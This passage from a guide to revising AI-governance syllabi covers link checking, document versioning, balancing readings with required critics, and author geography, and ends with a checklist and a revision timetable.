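The teacher can then label each affected reading "replace", "add an update" or "history". The veto article works well as history if students read it with SB 53 and ask what changed between the two bills. In most lists, the legal and political readings need this check first. Technical papers need it too when they make claims about what models can't do or how much compute models need.

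### Links that work for students

ILINA's five expired links were download addresses from SSRN, a site where scholars share papers. Three of the papers are mandatory, including two of the seven legal readings. Those two account for 40 of the 52 numbered legal pages.

A broken link can therefore change the balance of a course, just as overload does. These links are easy to repair because each address ends with the paper's permanent SSRN number, which leads to its abstract page. Anyone copying a link should use the address of that page, not the one behind the download button.

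It is safer to test every link in a private browser window, on a network outside the university, because the teacher may otherwise be logged in to a library or a private folder. The Stanford course keeps two long papers on competition in Google Drive folders, and students who can't open a *Foreign Affairs* article have to get it from the course's internal site. A teacher elsewhere will need another source for at least the article.

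A working link can also lead to the wrong text. Stanford assigns Anthropic's 2024 announcement of its updated safety policy but links to a page where the company also posts later updates. BlueDot avoids this by linking to a PDF of version 3.4 of the policy. A syllabus should give the version number or date of any document that its publisher revises, and the teacher should keep a copy.

### Opposing readings and where authors work

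In *Closed Classrooms?*, Shields, Avnur and Muravchik (2025) developed a way to check whether teachers assign influential texts alongside their critics. They used Open Syllabus, a database of millions of syllabi, to study teaching on race and criminal justice, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and abortion. For each subject, they chose widely cited texts and prominent critics, then counted how often both appeared on the same syllabus. They counted only syllabi from after the criticism came out, because earlier ones couldn't have included it.

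One of the texts was Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, about mass imprisonment in America. Of the 4,309 syllabi that assigned it from 2012 on, 149, or 3.5%, also assigned a well-known critique by the law professor James Forman Jr. The few teachers who assigned Forman's critique usually wanted a debate, and 82% of their syllabi included Alexander's book.

Shields and colleagues could not tell from the database how many syllabi had at least one critic of any kind, and a lecturer may explain an objection that isn't in the readings, so the working paper doesn't show that 96.5% of the courses were one-sided. A teacher checking a single syllabus can tell whether it includes critics. They can list the contested claims, name the best critic of each, and see whether students have to read that critic.

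Stanford balances its readings on the danger from advanced AI well by requiring both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. ILINA's third class asks whether people overstate the risk, but its discussion between the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell is only a suggested reading. BlueDot Impact's 2023 course listed an article on arguments for AI safety being less important as an optional resource in *Unit 2* and again in the next unit. Students who are short of time skip optional readings first, so an optional reading by a critic shouldn't count towards balance.

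ILINA's sixth class, on how much evidence should justify stricter rules, has a subtler gap. The first of its three required texts criticises demands for too much evidence, the second argues that states have a duty to regulate, and the third explains how developers could make a case that a system is safe. Judging by their titles, none argues for waiting for more evidence. ILINA could add the five-page proposal by Bommasani and colleagues without dropping anything. Stanford assigns it with the first of the three texts.

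BlueDot has improved on this point. Its 2023 list included Katja Grace's essay on slowing down AI with no opposing reading, while the current unit requires readings by Bostrom and Belrose. Its page on open weights includes both a paper by Kapoor and colleagues on measuring the added risk of open models and Ryan Greenblatt's argument about when release becomes too dangerous. BlueDot estimates that the reading on that page takes two hours and 50 minutes.

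The geographical check is rougher. It counts each reading by where the first-named author or publishing body worked, so it misses later-named authors such as Julian Wright of the National University of Singapore, who co-wrote a paper on competition policy on Stanford's list. By this count, three to six of Stanford's 128 readings come from outside the US and Europe, depending on how one treats people with Canadian ties. ILINA has about three of 26, and BlueDot's 2023 course has none of 35.

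Where an author works is also a poor guide to their viewpoint. A scholar in Jerusalem may write about American law for an American journal, and a Kenyan may write about Africa from Washington. The teacher should therefore also check which countries' choices the readings explain, and whether those countries appear in one session or several. ILINA could easily improve its syllabus by requiring Abungu's co-written article on why countries in the Global South should care about advanced AI, which is only a suggested reading in week 3.

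### A checklist and a revision schedule

Before publishing a syllabus, a teacher should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Do the technical, legal and political shares fit the course's aims, even after recoding the doubtful items?
- Can a slower reader finish each week's work in the time allowed, including assignments?
- Does every long text have page or section numbers?
- Has someone checked each legal and political reading against later events?
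- Can a student open every link without the teacher's login?
- Does each contested claim have a required critic?
- Do students read about countries other than the US and EU members in more than one session?

Some revision dates come from the law itself, like December 2, 2027, when the EU's postponed duties for hiring software start. A teacher can put such dates in a calendar when adding the reading. The other checks follow the term:

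| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Two months before the course | Code the list, estimate the hours, cut readings and add missing critics |
| Two weeks before each class | Test the links and look for new laws, rulings or model results |
| The day before | Check any rule that the class will treat as current |
| At the end of each class | Ask students anonymously which texts they finished and how long they took |
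| After the course | Recount the balance using what students actually read, and save the old version with its date |
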